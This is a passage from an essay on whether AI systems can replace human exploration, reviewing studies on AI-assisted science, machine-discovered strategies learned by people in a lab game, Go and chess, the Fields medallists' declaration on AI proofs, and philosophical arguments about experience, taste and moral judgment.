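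A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the employee standard. In the October round, the models had done better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones requiring judgment. That may be why a model can explore an unfamiliar game more efficiently than most people and still struggle to plan research. In a game, the model keeps getting feedback on its guesses about the rules, but it gets none on a research plan until someone competent reads it.

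These weaknesses may not last. Epoch removed the task of making basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Sherburn found that the best models' advantage in designing experiments had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. Such progress is easiest to see, and probably easiest to achieve, on tasks that can be scored. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes important tasks that are hard to check, and that automating them could produce systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss. Epoch's staff caught the mistake about the empty answers because they knew how the experiment should have looked.

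### What scientists study when they use AI

None of these tests shows what happens to a whole field. Hao, Xu and colleagues made the largest attempt to show this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI and applied it to 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

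Papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues mapped every paper so that similar topics lay close together, drew batches of papers, and measured how far the most distant paper in each batch lay from the centre. The typical distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people follow up on one popular result without building on each other's work.

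Hao and colleagues studied people using AI tools, mostly older machine learning that recognises patterns in data, and took only a preliminary look at the years since ChatGPT. Their study therefore can't show how widely an AI system would search on its own. They also say they can't fully establish cause and effect. AI is most useful where data are plentiful, and they found that the availability of data was a major factor in which topics drew AI research. Scientists in data-rich areas may have been working on similar problems before they adopted AI.

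The 4.63 percent is the difference in coverage between AI papers and other papers, not the amount by which science as a whole has narrowed. Only 0.75 percent of the papers in the study used AI, and the rest still cover the wider ground. Science as a whole would narrow if AI drew scientists away from questions with little data, which is likely given the rewards, but the comparison doesn't measure how many have moved. One result suggests broadening instead, since the papers that cite a given AI paper cover slightly more ground than those that cite a comparable paper without AI.

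Human scientists also crowd together without AI. Hao and colleagues measured inequality in citations with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper gets the same number and close to 1 if one paper gets them all. It was 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for the rest. University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a summary from the same project, attributes this crowding to local incentives that push scientists to optimise what they already know. An AI explorer therefore only has to match the actual research community, which chases citations, rather than an ideal one of bold and independent researchers.

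This is a fair reply to anyone who romanticises human exploration, but it is a weaker argument for replacing it, because language models learn from the papers that the crowd wrote. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly stayed with the approach that already dominated the literature. Automated laboratories could help because they can collect data where none exist. Hao and colleagues recommend building AI that extends what scientists can sense and test, as well as how they analyse existing data.

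AI agents might also have an advantage over scientists that no study here measures. An agent has no career to protect, so a funder could set a thousand of them to work on unfashionable questions that would be too risky for a young researcher. The scientists in Hao and colleagues' data were competing for jobs and citations, so their choices are weak evidence about such a programme. Someone would still have to choose the questions. If the funder left that to a model whose judgment was no better than the scores on *TASTE*, a large share of the agents would work on projects that experienced researchers would have turned down.

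## Experiments on whether people can learn what machines discover

If agents working on unfashionable questions found something that people had missed, people could benefit in two ways. They could keep relying on the machine for answers, as biologists do with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Or they could learn the discovery themselves and teach it to others, which would leave them better off even without the machine. To do that, they must recognise that the new way is better than their own, be able to use it, and keep passing it on as people come and go. Researchers have looked for this kind of learning in a laboratory game and among professional Go and chess players.

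### A strategy that outlasted the machines

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) paid 1,155 people to play the laboratory game online. A player makes ten moves through a network of 12 positions, gaining or losing points on each move, and sees only the moves available from the current position. Someone who always takes the most rewarding move can earn at most 200 points per move, or 2,000 in total. To reach moves worth 400 points, a player must first accept at least three losses of 50. Three of these losses followed by seven 400-point moves give a total of 2,650 points.

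The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other 15, three of the eight first-generation players were programs trained by reinforcement learning, and all later players were human. People in the first generation practised on six networks in five minutes, while a program played 20,000 practice games in about the same time. The program also settled on the short-sighted strategy at first and found the better one only with more practice, so much of its advantage probably came from the number of trials.

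Each player in a later generation saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the generation before, and chose one to learn from. The researchers told players that some of the five might be machines, but not which ones. The learner watched the chosen player solve a network, repeated the moves and then tried the same network alone. After four such lessons, the learner played four new networks, and recordings of those attempts served as lessons for the next generation. No player had the same network in more than one lesson or test, so memorising a route did not help.

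Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that player. In the 15 mixed populations, 90 percent of the first human learners chose a machine as their teacher. In nine of these populations, people used the strategy in every later generation, long after the machines were gone. In the other six, someone learned the strategy directly from a machine, but it later died out.

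People in the mixed populations scored about 309 points more per game, on average, than people in the all-human ones. The gap was 405 points in the generation that could learn from the machines and 229 in the last generation. Both figures are very uncertain, but some of the benefit may have been lost over time.

The researchers classified populations by their best players, so a strategy could survive even if many people never learned it. When describing in writing how they played, only about 30 to 50 percent of people in each generation of the mixed populations mentioned accepting losses on purpose, compared with almost nobody in the all-human populations. The descriptions are still good evidence that many people in the mixed populations understood the principle, because they weren't passed on, so players couldn't copy them.

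### Three conditions and a simulation

Brinkmann and colleagues draw three conditions from the theory of cultural evolution. For a machine's discovery to have a lasting effect on what people do, it must be hard enough that people rarely find it themselves, easy enough for them to learn and pass on, and recognisably better than the alternatives. They had to adjust the game until it met all three. In pilot versions, people either found the best strategy without help or couldn't learn it because it needed a long, exact sequence of moves. The experiment therefore establishes that people can inherit a machine's discovery, but not how many machine discoveries meet these conditions.

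To vary the conditions more freely, the researchers built a simulation with the same five generations of eight players. Simulated machines were 1,000 times as likely as simulated people to discover the best strategy. When learners copied the most successful of five players from the previous generation, adding machines let the population acquire and keep strategies that people would almost never have found. This benefit disappeared when learners copied someone at random.

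Simple probability explains most of the difference. A learner who sees five of the eight previous players, and can tell who did best, needs only one of those five to be good.

| Players using the best strategy, out of 8 | Chance that a random choice is one of them | Chance that at least one is among the five on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 89% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 50% or more | 100% |

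Suppose a learner who copies a good player picks up the strategy 80 percent of the time. If everyone chooses whom to copy at random, the share using the strategy falls on average from 37.5 percent in the first generation to 15 percent in the fifth, because each round of copying loses a fifth of the strategy's users and nothing replaces them. If everyone copies the best player available, the share rises to nearly 80 percent in one generation and stays at about that level. Even then, a group of eight can lose the strategy through bad luck if learning succeeds less often. This may have happened in the six populations that forgot it.

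However, the simulation compares only two extremes, almost perfect information about whom to copy and none. The short-sighted strategy earns 1,400 points on average and the best one 2,200, with so little random variation that the scores almost always identify the better player. Most real choices of whom to copy fall somewhere in between, and the simulation doesn't show how much information is enough.

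Rogers' paradox depends on a changing environment, which neither the game nor the simulation includes. Early losses led to large gains in every generation, so the machines' discovery never went out of date. If the rule had changed after the machines left, the people who inherited the strategy would have needed to notice their scores falling and look for a new strategy. In the all-human populations, such searches succeeded once in 600. The experiment is good evidence that people can keep what a machine finds, but little evidence that they could do without further exploration by machines or people.

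### Go after AlphaGo

Go is an example of machine discoveries reaching an established human community. AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and strong Go programs became available over the following year. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a later program, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move KataGo rated best.

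The quality of human play had barely improved in 66 years, and then it rose sharply. Players also began playing new sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence found in no earlier game in their records. This move should come later as records accumulate, but after AlphaGo it began to come sooner.

The quality gap between novel and familiar moves also narrowed. Before 2016, a novel move scored 0.61 lower on the researchers' quality index than a comparable familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 and novel ones by about 1.11, which left novel moves only 0.09 behind.

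Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 60 percent of human moves differed from the program's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, though by then nearly every game has reached a position that no one has seen before. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. They seem to have learned something more general than a list of moves.

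All professionals gained access to the programs at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. But the rise came after such a long flat period that it is very unlikely to have had another cause. It is less certain how radical the change was. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe AlphaGo's strategies as "alien" to human culture. Brinkmann and colleagues cite later research on opening moves, in which the shifts look subtler and less alien when compared with the longer history of the game.

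Under Rogers' model, players who could copy a much stronger source should explore less. By this measure they explored more, perhaps because they had learned from the programs that moves everyone dismissed could be good. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes AI will add to human exploration, but it doesn't show that the exploration was independent, since hundreds of players may have picked up the idea behind a new move from the same few programs. The players also never lost access to the programs, so we can't tell from Go how much they would retain without them.

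### Lessons for grandmasters

Go players worked out for themselves what they could learn from the programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead extracted ideas from a self-taught chess program and taught them to four grandmasters. There was some reason to think this was possible, because *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already identified many human chess concepts in the program's network, although the program had never seen a human game.

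The method treats a concept as a direction in the space of numbers the network uses to represent a position. The researchers kept a concept only if another AI could learn it from examples and if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games. They had no words for the remaining concepts, so they taught each one through chess positions in which it mattered. The grandmasters first chose moves unaided, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same positions, and finally tried new positions that involved the same concepts.

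The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives each player's results, counting an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, going from a combined 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But each test had only 12 or 16 positions, and the fourth player's gain was a single extra answer. No grandmaster took both tests without the lesson in between, so easier positions on the second test or growing familiarity with the format could explain part of the gain. The study also didn't check whether the players later used the ideas in tournaments.

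One failure involved the concept of valuing space and active pieces above extra material or a safe king. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such position before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned the right move in their comments and then chose a more familiar one. This was sometimes reasonable, because AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent and has no reason to hurry or avoid complications. A person with a running clock may do better with a slightly weaker move that is easier to follow up, so some machine discoveries are improvements only for a player who can calculate like the machine.

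### When no score shows whom to copy

In all three cases, people could see which players were doing better. The laboratory game displayed average scores, AlphaGo had beaten a champion in public, and the grandmasters knew that AlphaZero played better than any human. A visible score lets people adopt a method before they understand it, and they can come to understand it with practice.

Early scores in a game can hide which strategy is better. After three moves of the best strategy in the laboratory game, a player could be 150 points down, while a short-sighted player could be 600 points up. If learners had seen only those scores, they would have had good reason to copy the short-sighted player. For many decisions outside games, early results can mislead people for years. A savings plan that accepts early losses may look worse than a cautious one for a decade, and people who needed to know which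 was better may have retired by then.

Without a clear score, people probably decide what to copy based on reputation, familiarity or their view of AI. These cues can be useful, but they may also steer people away from a better method that seems strange. Shin and colleagues point to earlier research in which even experts failed to adopt an unfamiliar option that was objectively better, because a familiar one had worked for others. Resistance is sometimes reasonable, though. Brinkmann and colleagues note that people may have left some strategies unexplored for good reasons, such as ethical ones, and a high score would not reveal those reasons.

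### Proofs that people have yet to understand

Even in mathematics, where proof checkers seem to give the clearest score of all, knowing that a proof is correct doesn't tell a reader which of its ideas are worth learning. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces in full. The declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett).

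The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They argue that solving a famous problem used to require new insights, so a solution was a reliable sign of them. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying those insights, until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks and often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts faster will damage the "human transmission chain" between mathematicians. But they think AI could also speed up real understanding.

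Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks a community of mathematicians can reach that understanding after a machine has produced the proof. Mathematicians already do something similar with human proofs, some of which run to thousands of pages, and they routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. Nguyen also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once occupied very talented people but can now be done by anyone with a satellite receiver.

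The comparison works for most users of mathematics, who need only a result they can trust. It is weaker as a reply to the medallists, because most people can do without understanding something only as long as somebody else understands it, and engineers still understand satellite navigation and can repair it. The economist Tyler Cowen expects a similar change in economics. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), he imagines fewer economists keeping the field's basic insights in their heads, since they could get the right answer from an AI. He finds this disturbing but still expects enormous benefits for economic science.

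Events since the declaration give each side some support. Two specialists absorbed the 3SUM algorithm within weeks, much as Nguyen would predict, while the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been far harder to follow. Both proofs were correct and beyond what people had managed, so they differed mainly in how hard they were to learn from. Ease of learning is one of Brinkmann and colleagues' three conditions, and it can change as people rewrite a proof with AI's help.

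A later explanation may not replace what people learn by attempting a problem. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11, which included writing out the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and those differ by 6 each time. Gowers found that repeated differences eventually become constant for any power. This didn't come close to proving the theorem, but when the topic came up in lessons years later, Gowers understood it much better than if a teacher had been the first to explain it.

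Euler had settled the case of the theorem that Gowers was attempting, the one about cubes, more than 200 years earlier. A solved problem can therefore still teach someone who tries it without looking up the answer. If machines solve every famous problem, students will still have exercises, but they may lose the hope of being first. That hope clearly appealed to the young Gowers, and it is hard to know how many students would keep trying without it. Chess and Go players carried on after machines surpassed them, but they still had human opponents to beat.

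Gowers declined to sign the declaration for a different reason. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, lean towards seeking understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to call either attitude wrong. Other critics think the medallists are too easy on their own profession. M. Levent Doğan, whose response appears alongside Nguyen's, points out that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they produce. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, likewise doubts that mathematicians have nurtured students and ideas with the care that the declaration describes. If they are right, solved problems were already a poor measure of understanding before AI made this much harder to ignore.

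Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes rewarding understanding more directly by giving mathematicians academic credit for "motivated explanations", which make clear how someone could have thought of an idea. Unlike a proof, which usually starts with definitions and must be correct throughout, a motivated explanation introduces a definition only once the reader can see the need for it, and may begin with a plausible mistake. Sanderson admits that no program like Lean will ever check such explanations, but suggests asking whether the origin of each new idea is clear. Readers would have to answer that, so mathematicians' own responses would become part of the ground truth.

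The chess study suggests a stricter test. Researchers could give mathematicians a set of problems, let them study an explanation of a machine's proof, and then count how many new problems of the same kind they solve. A comparison group would study something else. Researchers could then compare explanations by a visible score, like the one players competed on in the laboratory game, but the score would again be a count of solved problems.

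## Arguments about values, tastes and lived experience

Suppose a councillor proposes closing a town's one large care home for old people and opening ordinary houses instead. Eight residents would share each house with a few paid carers, and neighbours would take turns cooking and keeping them company. An AI system could work out what the houses would cost and how many carers they would need. It is harder to see how the system could find out, without involving people, whether the residents would be happy there or whether the neighbours would have too much to do.

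That difficulty suggests an argument that AI cannot replace human exploration of such questions:

1. Some questions are human-grounded, which means that people's responses, experiences or considered judgments settle the answer.
2. Nobody can answer a human-grounded question without evidence of how people respond.
3. An AI system's own trials, in a proof checker, a simulator or a laboratory, don't produce that evidence.
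4. So an AI system can't answer human-grounded questions through its own trials.
5. People can supply the missing evidence only by exploring for themselves.
6. So AI can't replace human exploration of these questions.

Premise 1 is true of some questions, such as whether a cake tastes good. Philosophers disagree about which other questions it is true of, especially moral ones.

Premise 2 is true only if old evidence counts. Nobody needs a new trial to learn that residents will object to cold baths, because people have complained about them for centuries and language models are trained on those complaints. New evidence matters when an option is new, when people have changed, or when nobody recorded how the people concerned felt. Even then, a model might predict their responses from data about similar people, though someone would have to measure the accuracy of those predictions.

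Premise 3 depends on where the AI runs its trials. Trials in a proof checker can't reveal whether a resident is lonely, but an AI system can also change something in the house and ask her about it.

Premise 5 is the most doubtful. A resident who eats whatever arrives and says whether she liked it supplies evidence without choosing what to try. So people might have to keep judging the options while AI takes over proposing them. Whether that would be enough depends on the kind of question.

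### How something feels now

Some questions are about reactions people can report within minutes, such as whether the soup is warm enough or whether it hurts when a carer lifts them out of the bath. Silver and Sutton count a person's report of taste, tiredness or pain as a grounded reward. In their view, learning from people in this way is still learning from experience. A dog, for example, learns entirely from experience, and that experience includes people.

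This is a good reply in the case of the shared house. An assistant could vary the breakfast hour, or the way a carer supports a resident's sore shoulder, then ask her about it the same day and keep whatever she preferred. A specialist in elder care knows a lot about shoulders in general but could easily guess wrong about hers.

No outsider can overrule a care home resident's feelings. Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* describes the view that "all sentiment is right", because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. If the bath feels too hot to her, it is too hot for her. But what she says can still be misleading. She may praise the soup to spare the cook's feelings, or keep quiet about a rough carer because she needs that carer to come when she rings at night. Collecting reports from more residents wouldn't remove this error, because they all depend on the staff and so have a similar reason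 to sound content.

Reports also take time to collect. If the assistant changes one thing a week for each resident, a house of eight provides about 400 trials a year, far fewer than AlphaProof's practice proofs. Silver and Sutton accept that real-world trials can't go faster than the events they measure, and suggest that this may slow AI's self-improvement. A thousand houses could pool about 400,000 trials a year, which would help the assistant learn about whatever their residents have in common.

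The optimistic reply mostly succeeds for questions like these. Residents have to keep answering, but they would lose little by letting an assistant think of new breakfast hours.

### What people learn only by living through it

Moving into the house is a much bigger step than trying a new breakfast. Someone who has washed herself for eighty years may be unable to imagine having a stranger do it, and after a year of it she may care about different things. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, defines a transformative experience as one that is both epistemically and personally transformative. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes the person's core preferences or sense of who they are.

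The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses Paul's example of tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, to illustrate the epistemic kind of transformative experience. Hearing that durian smells of dead rats doesn't tell a newcomer how it tastes or whether she will enjoy it. The stakes of trying a new food are usually low, because anyone who dislikes it can stop eating. Having a child, Paul's main real-life example, is irreversible and can change what a parent wants from life.

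Growing old can have similar effects. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) extends Paul's idea to vulnerability, dependence and affliction, and argues that many transformations happen gradually. A resident may accept help with her shoes, then her bath and then her meals, without ever deciding to become dependent.

Paul also imagines an offer to become a vampire. The vampires all recommend it, but the change may have altered what they want, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their contentment. Similarly, a woman may dread moving into the shared house and say a year later that she is happy. Even if an AI system recorded both answers perfectly, the record would not show which one to use in judging whether the move was good for her.

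If Paul is right that other people can't tell you what an experience will be like for you, then a neighbour's year living in a house can't replace your own. Taken strictly, her argument limits what people can learn from each other about such experiences, so it gives no special reason to prefer human explorers to AI.

The town is asking the more modest question of how people like its residents usually fare. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects several reasons to think that others' experience can help answer it. Harman argues that looking after a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like. Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination can work up gradually from babysitting to imagining being a parent. Similarly, someone who has lived in a barracks or spent a month in hospital already knows part of what the shared house would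 be like. Paul replies to Harman that a person with sufficiently similar experience may already have been through the transformation. That reply is consistent, but it also means that fewer people face the choice in complete ignorance.

Statistics can also help, within limits that the philosopher Sarah Moss has pointed out. Suppose 70 percent of people in existing shared houses say after a year that they are glad they moved, but only 30 percent of those who had lived alone for decades do. A widow who has lived alone for thirty years can't conclude that she has a 70 percent chance of being glad. By Moss's account, someone who is unsure which group she belongs to can't conclude this either.

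An AI system could search thousands of records for people who resemble the widow, and would probably do this better than her friends or her doctor. But the more traits it matches on, the fewer people remain. Five yes-or-no traits divide 1,000 former residents into 32 groups of about 31 people each, and ten traits divide them into 1,024 groups of about one person each. The system can combine similar groups, but then it has to assume that the differences between them don't matter.

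An AI system would have no such records for the first house of a new kind. Somebody has to live in the house before anyone can say how it turned out. That first resident takes a risk, especially if she sells her home to move in, and she may be able to make only one such move in the rest of her life. A faster AI could design more houses, but it couldn't shorten the time she has to live in one to find out what it's like.

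### Whether an AI's own experiences would be evidence

AI systems might eventually be able to try things before people do if they could have experiences of their own. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) write that reinforcement learning gives an agent experience in the sense of continual interaction with its surroundings, but they find other features of living creatures' experience absent or weakly developed. Events matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive, whereas an AI agent's standard of success comes from outside, through its reward. An organism's body also shapes what it can perceive, but AI researchers mostly treat the body as an engineering detail.

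Their analysis doesn't settle whether an AI system could feel anything. Suppose one did, and it disliked being cut off from other agents. To learn whether its dislike predicted an old woman's loneliness, researchers would have to compare it with her own reports. If the two matched well, researchers could use the AI's reactions in place of some of hers, as they would use any calibrated instrument. They would have least reason to trust the AI's reactions in a new kind of house, where nobody had yet checked the match.

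People already fail to understand some of each other's experiences, even though they have more in common with each other than with an AI system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone who has always been able to see cannot appreciate what it is like to be blind. An AI system that learned from human writing might share more of our reactions than its lack of a human body suggests. But the similarity would come from what people had already reported, so it would be a poor guide to anything they left out.

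### Who judges the garden

Settling a question of taste can require more than asking people how they feel today. Residents may like a sitting room when they move in and find it dreary by spring, or come to love a garden that looked bare at first. Hume held that beauty exists only in the mind that perceives it, but he thought some people judge it better than others. He observed that nobody takes seriously a critic who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal.

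Hume illustrates good judgment with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other apart from a slight taste of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the cask is empty, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

The key proves that the men could detect leather and iron, but it doesn't prove that wine is better without them. A chemical sensor might have found both, so an AI system with suitable sensors could surpass people at noticing small ingredients, which is part of what Hume calls delicacy. It might also do well on a true judge's other qualities, which are good sense, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. But Hume's judge also needs "delicate sentiment", and so must feel the pleasure or displeasure that the work tends to produce. An AI that felt nothing could at best predict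 what true judges would say.

Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges. An AI trained on their past verdicts could predict their verdict on a new garden, and that might be good enough for a while. But Hume thought that people's first impressions of an unfamiliar art are confused, and that they improve through practice and comparison. If an AI always told people which gardens were good and why, fewer of them would compare gardens themselves. Eventually there might be few competent judges left whose verdict the AI could predict.

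Two good judges can differ without either being at fault. Hume suggests that a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and says that no standard can rank such preferences. So a good design that delights a young architect may not suit older residents, and an AI would have to learn what older people like from them.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that people would lose something even if an AI's verdicts were always correct. *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* argues that judgments about art can be right or wrong, but that the main value of appreciating art lies in trying to judge it correctly. Someone solving a puzzle also wants the right answer, but looking it up would defeat the purpose.

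One of Nguyen's examples is Brandon, who follows an audio tour through every museum. He looks at each painting it mentions, finds each detail it describes, and accepts the tour's judgment only after seeing the relevant qualities for himself. Nguyen would trust Brandon's opinions but thinks his aesthetic life is impoverished, because he never decides what to look at or forms an interpretation of his own. Nguyen contrasts him with Kate, who thinks hard about the films she sees but sometimes judges ones she hasn't seen. Her opinion of an unseen film is worth little, but Nguyen considers her aesthetic life much richer than Brandon's.

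Brandon has all the right experiences without choosing any of them, and people would be in the same position if AI proposed everything they tried. But Brandon mainly loses his own enjoyment and skill, so his case doesn't by itself show that society would know less. He could also keep the audio guide but use it only as a starting point, which Nguyen doesn't object to. Similarly, residents could ask an AI assistant for ten garden plans, argue about them, and then plant a garden to their own plan.

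### Whether to lock the door

Moral questions remain even when everyone's feelings are known. Suppose a resident with dementia goes out at night to look for a home he left forty years ago. His daughter wants the house where he lives now to lock its front door. He protests whenever he finds it locked, and other residents say the locked door makes them feel like prisoners. Someone still has to decide how much each of these feelings should count.

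What would make that decision right depends on what moral truth is. According to moral realism, moral facts hold independently of what anyone thinks or feels (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Anti-Realism*). According to constructivism, moral truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructivism in Metaethics*). According to response-dependence, an act is wrong if certain people would respond to it in a certain way, such as with disapproval, in certain circumstances.

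If realism is true, the argument fails at premise 1 for basic moral questions, because people's responses don't settle them. A realist may hold that an AI could reach moral truth by reasoning, much as AI systems have helped to prove mathematical theorems. It could compare far more cases than any philosopher and find contradictions that people had overlooked. It would still need to learn from the residents how the locked door affects them, because applying a moral principle requires knowing the facts.

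The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to checking. Lean can confirm a proof regardless of who wrote it, but no comparable tool exists for moral arguments. People test moral theories largely by considering whether they can accept the theories' verdicts on reflection, so human judgments would remain important evidence even if they weren't the ground truth. A moral realist could fairly reply that human philosophers have no such tool either. That is a reason to consider an AI's moral arguments on their merits, but not to trust its verdicts as we would a checked proof.

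Realists also have to explain why people are reluctant to defer to anyone about morality. Nguyen describes an argument by Sarah McGrath, who points out that people who only wanted correct moral beliefs ought to defer to someone more reliable. But most of us think there is something wrong with doing so. Some philosophers infer that moral judgments express a person's own commitments and don't report objective truths. A simpler explanation is that we can't tell who is reliable, because no moral adviser, human or AI, has a record that anyone can check against events, as a weather forecaster does.

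If constructivism is true, what an AI could settle depends largely on the conditions of agreement. PhilPapers' *Moral Constructivism* describes moral principles as something human practical reason constructs rather than discovers. If the procedure requires only consistent reasoning from stated conditions, an AI could carry it out, and might count as one of the rational agents whose agreement matters. On versions that start from what a particular person already values, the AI would first have to learn what the father and daughter value, which they may still be working out as they argue about the door.

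Response-dependence is the best support for the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives the general form: an action x has a moral property M if and only if a subject S would have response R to x in circumstances C. How sensible the theory is depends on how those letters are filled in. In the entry's example of an absurd version, an action is wrong if J. Edgar Hoover would snicker at it first thing in the morning.

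*Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) likewise defines wrongness by the responses of "specified sorts of being". If these beings are the townspeople as they are now, a survey could largely answer the question. If they are fully informed people, nobody can observe their responses directly, because nobody is fully informed. An AI could bring people closer to being fully informed by explaining the facts and helping the daughter imagine the locked door from her father's side. The responses would still have to be human, unless the specified beings included AI systems.

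The circumstances have to be defined without assuming the answer. If the town counts only the responses of people who judge such things correctly, any group will be right about the door. Consulting only residents who had "adjusted well" to the lock would be nearly the same mistake.

### Measuring instruments and explorers

An assistant could gather all this human evidence and still take over the choice of what to try. Suppose it proposes every change in the shared house, from the breakfast menu to the rule about the door. The residents live with each change and say what they think of it, and the assistant keeps what they endorse. Its conclusions depend on human evidence, but the residents only measure the results, as the oven thermometer does in the test kitchen. To be explorers, they would also have to choose what to try.

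That matters because a rating covers only what someone asked about. A retired clock repairer might give the house eight out of ten every week. Then one afternoon he mends a neighbour's clock, and soon people from several streets bring him theirs. He realises he had missed being useful. He could hardly have reported this when the assistant asked about the meals and the heating, and he may not have known it until he picked up the clock.

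A good assistant might have suggested the clocks first. It could have asked about his working life and known that many old people miss being needed. Silver and Sutton also let users set the goal and correct the system when they are dissatisfied, which an instrument doesn't do. This helps guard against a system that pursues the wrong thing, though they acknowledge that it can't guarantee a perfect match with what people want. It works best when people can tell that something is wrong, and the clock repairer, who was fairly satisfied, might not have noticed. The assistant's own suggestions may also change the preferences it is trying to measure.

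If the same assistant runs a thousand houses and doesn't think of clocks, the idea may not come up in any of them. A thousand groups of residents would probably make many worse suggestions, but some group might well think of it.

If old evidence is insufficient, the original argument is right that trials elsewhere can't answer human-grounded questions. But this shows only that people must remain instruments. To establish that they must also remain explorers, the argument needs a separate reason for people to choose what is tried.

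### Mill's case for choosing one's own trials

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill calls for "experiments of living", provided they don't injure others, so that people can find out in practice what different ways of life are worth. He accepts that it would be absurd to live as though nobody had learned anything before. He wants people to use others' experience but to decide for themselves how it applies to them.

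His reasons for not simply following custom do not all apply equally to an AI's advice. One is that other people's experience may be too narrow, or that they may have misinterpreted it. This objection would be weaker against an assistant with good records from thousands of houses than against a village tradition. Another is that a custom may suit most people but not a particular person, and an assistant that adjusts to each resident could do better there too.

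Mill's other reason is that people develop their judgment only by making choices, as they develop muscles only by using them. A more reliable assistant could therefore weaken people's judgment further, because it gives them less reason to choose for themselves. Mill concedes that someone might follow a good path without exercising any judgment, but asks what his "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He also thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for machines in human form, even if the machines could build our houses and say our prayers.

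Someone who cares only about comfort needn't accept this view of a good life. A frail resident may feel that she has made enough decisions and be glad to let someone else choose the menu. Mill's case for liberty is compatible with this, since being free to experiment doesn't oblige anyone to experiment.

A more practical objection is that a well-informed proposer could offer people more options than they would find by themselves. Mill writes that a man can't get a coat to fit him unless a tailor makes it to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that fitting him with a life is no easier. An AI could be both the tailor and the warehouse. Most residents have seen only two or three ways of living in old age, and if they designed a house unaided, they might produce a smaller version of the care home. An assistant could tell them about arrangements from other countries and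 centuries, and suggest some that nobody has tried.

People have good reason to get help with exploring, but a much weaker reason to stop choosing, because a large set of options is useful only if someone picks one. That choice is important because there can be too many possibilities to try. Twelve yes-or-no decisions about how a house is run, such as whether residents have front-door keys and whether children may visit at any hour, allow 4,096 different arrangements. A town with ten houses that tried each arrangement for a year would need about four centuries to try them all, so somebody has to reject nearly all of them before anyone has lived with them.

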